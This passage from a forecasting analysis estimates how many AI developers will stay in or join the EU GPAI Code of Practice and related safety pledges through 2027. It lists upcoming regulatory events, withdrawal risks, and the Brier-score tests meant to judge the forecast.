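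The Manifold market *Will the US Government issue a statement criticising the Code of Practice* stood at 69% during 2025. The government did criticise the Code that summer, but Bertuzzi's report shows that the main American signatories joined regardless. The market therefore predicted the politics reasonably well but would have been a poor guide to whether firms would sign.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that Congress would pass a bill on AI regulation by the end of that year (the question was listed beside *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). That figure covered less than three months under a Republican Congress, so it can't be compared directly with 10% for a longer period under a Democratic Congress. Forecasters also gave a 22% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet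 would publicly commit to specific limits on their systems' autonomy before 2027 (listed beside a question by AABoyles, 2020). The 22% figure fits the pattern in which developers promise tests and reports more readily than restraint.

### Events that would change the estimates

Several events in the coming year could settle one of the questions or change the weights:

| Date | Event | Effect on the forecast |
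|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The accord's signatories are to have an external auditor, an internal safety team and a timetable for technical controls | If all six confirm an auditor, add about 0.5 to the audit question |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Raise the EU enforcement scenario from 20% to 30% |
| January 2027 | Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress | Already included in the 10% for a US law |
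| 31 January 2027 | The accord's signatories are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting | If several miss the date, subtract about 0.5 from the audit question |
| About February 2027 | The White House task force's 120-day clock runs out | A new pledge could follow and settle the pledge question |
| November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | A pledge there would probably include Chinese developers, so expect a rate nearer 63% than 75% |

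Opening an investigation would hardly change the expected number of GPAI signatories. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "none" to "EU enforcement" adds only 0.03 expected signatories. A fine could matter more, but there is only about a 10% chance that a panel member will be fined by the end of 2027. The European Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act almost two years after opening proceedings.

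A US law is more plausible than it was before the midterms. LaCasse reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates have recently made proposals, and that Gates wants a separate AI regulator. But Trump can veto a bill, and it would be hard to reach a deal with Democrats on a law that overrides state rules. If a bill with mandatory audits passed one chamber with votes from both parties, the estimate should rise from 10% to about 25%.

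Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force that set the accord's dates, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. The G20 date comes from ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20. An agreement between governments would not settle how many developers will sign a pledge unless companies signed something too. Uuk notes that the EU is also pursuing international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, so the next pledge may come from somewhere else.

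No date is set for a revision of the GPAI Code. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of its codes as new standards emerge. There is perhaps a 20% chance that a revised text will be open for signature by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would sign subject to formal approval of "the current version", so it has already treated a change of text as a reason to decide again. Other signatories would probably do the same. A revision that mostly clarified the code would lose few signatures, but adding outside audits for every advanced model could reduce the expected number to about six.

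### The risk of withdrawal

The expected number of GPAI signatories reflects both losses and additions. On average, 6.56 of the seven current full signatories remain and 0.42 new ones join. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the seven leaves or drops a chapter. The trade dispute has only a 10% chance of happening but accounts for 30% of the expected losses, because it could lead several companies to leave together.

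A developer that wanted to reduce its exposure might drop the copyright chapter and keep the others. The forecast counts this as a loss, but a headline such as "OpenAI stays in the code" could leave it out. In January 2025, the four platforms cut their commitments under the disinformation code by 31%, but none of them left it.

Companies are less likely to withdraw publicly from a pledge than to quietly neglect it. The chance that any of the accord's six signatories publicly withdraws by the end of 2027 is about 10%. The chance that all six publicly confirm by 31 January 2027 that they have hired an auditor is only about 50%. xAI was late in finishing the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, and the White House statement sets a date for hiring an auditor but doesn't require a company to name the auditor.

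### What would prove the forecast wrong

Some results would count against the reasoning even if the totals came out right:

- Two or more American signatories leave the GPAI Code without a trade dispute. The exit rate of 4% a year would then be too low.
- Meta or xAI signs the whole code with its copyright chapter unchanged. Public refusals would then be less firm than the forecast assumes.
- Two Chinese developers sign the whole code. Headquarters would then deserve much less weight.
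- Fewer than half of the invited developers sign the next pledge, or OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse it. Earlier signatures would then be a poor guide.
- Eight or more developers sign a code with audits and fines but no added legal benefit. The forecast would have greatly overstated the deterrent effect of exposure.

The GPAI forecast should also do better than the simple rule that nobody changes position, which likewise predicts seven signatories. The two can be compared by their Brier scores, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If no developer changes position, the simple rule scores 0 and the forecast 0.004. If only OpenAI leaves, the simple rule scores 0.067 and the forecast 0.060. The estimates for individual developers will therefore have been worth making only if at least one of the 15 changes position and that developer had one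 of the less extreme probabilities.
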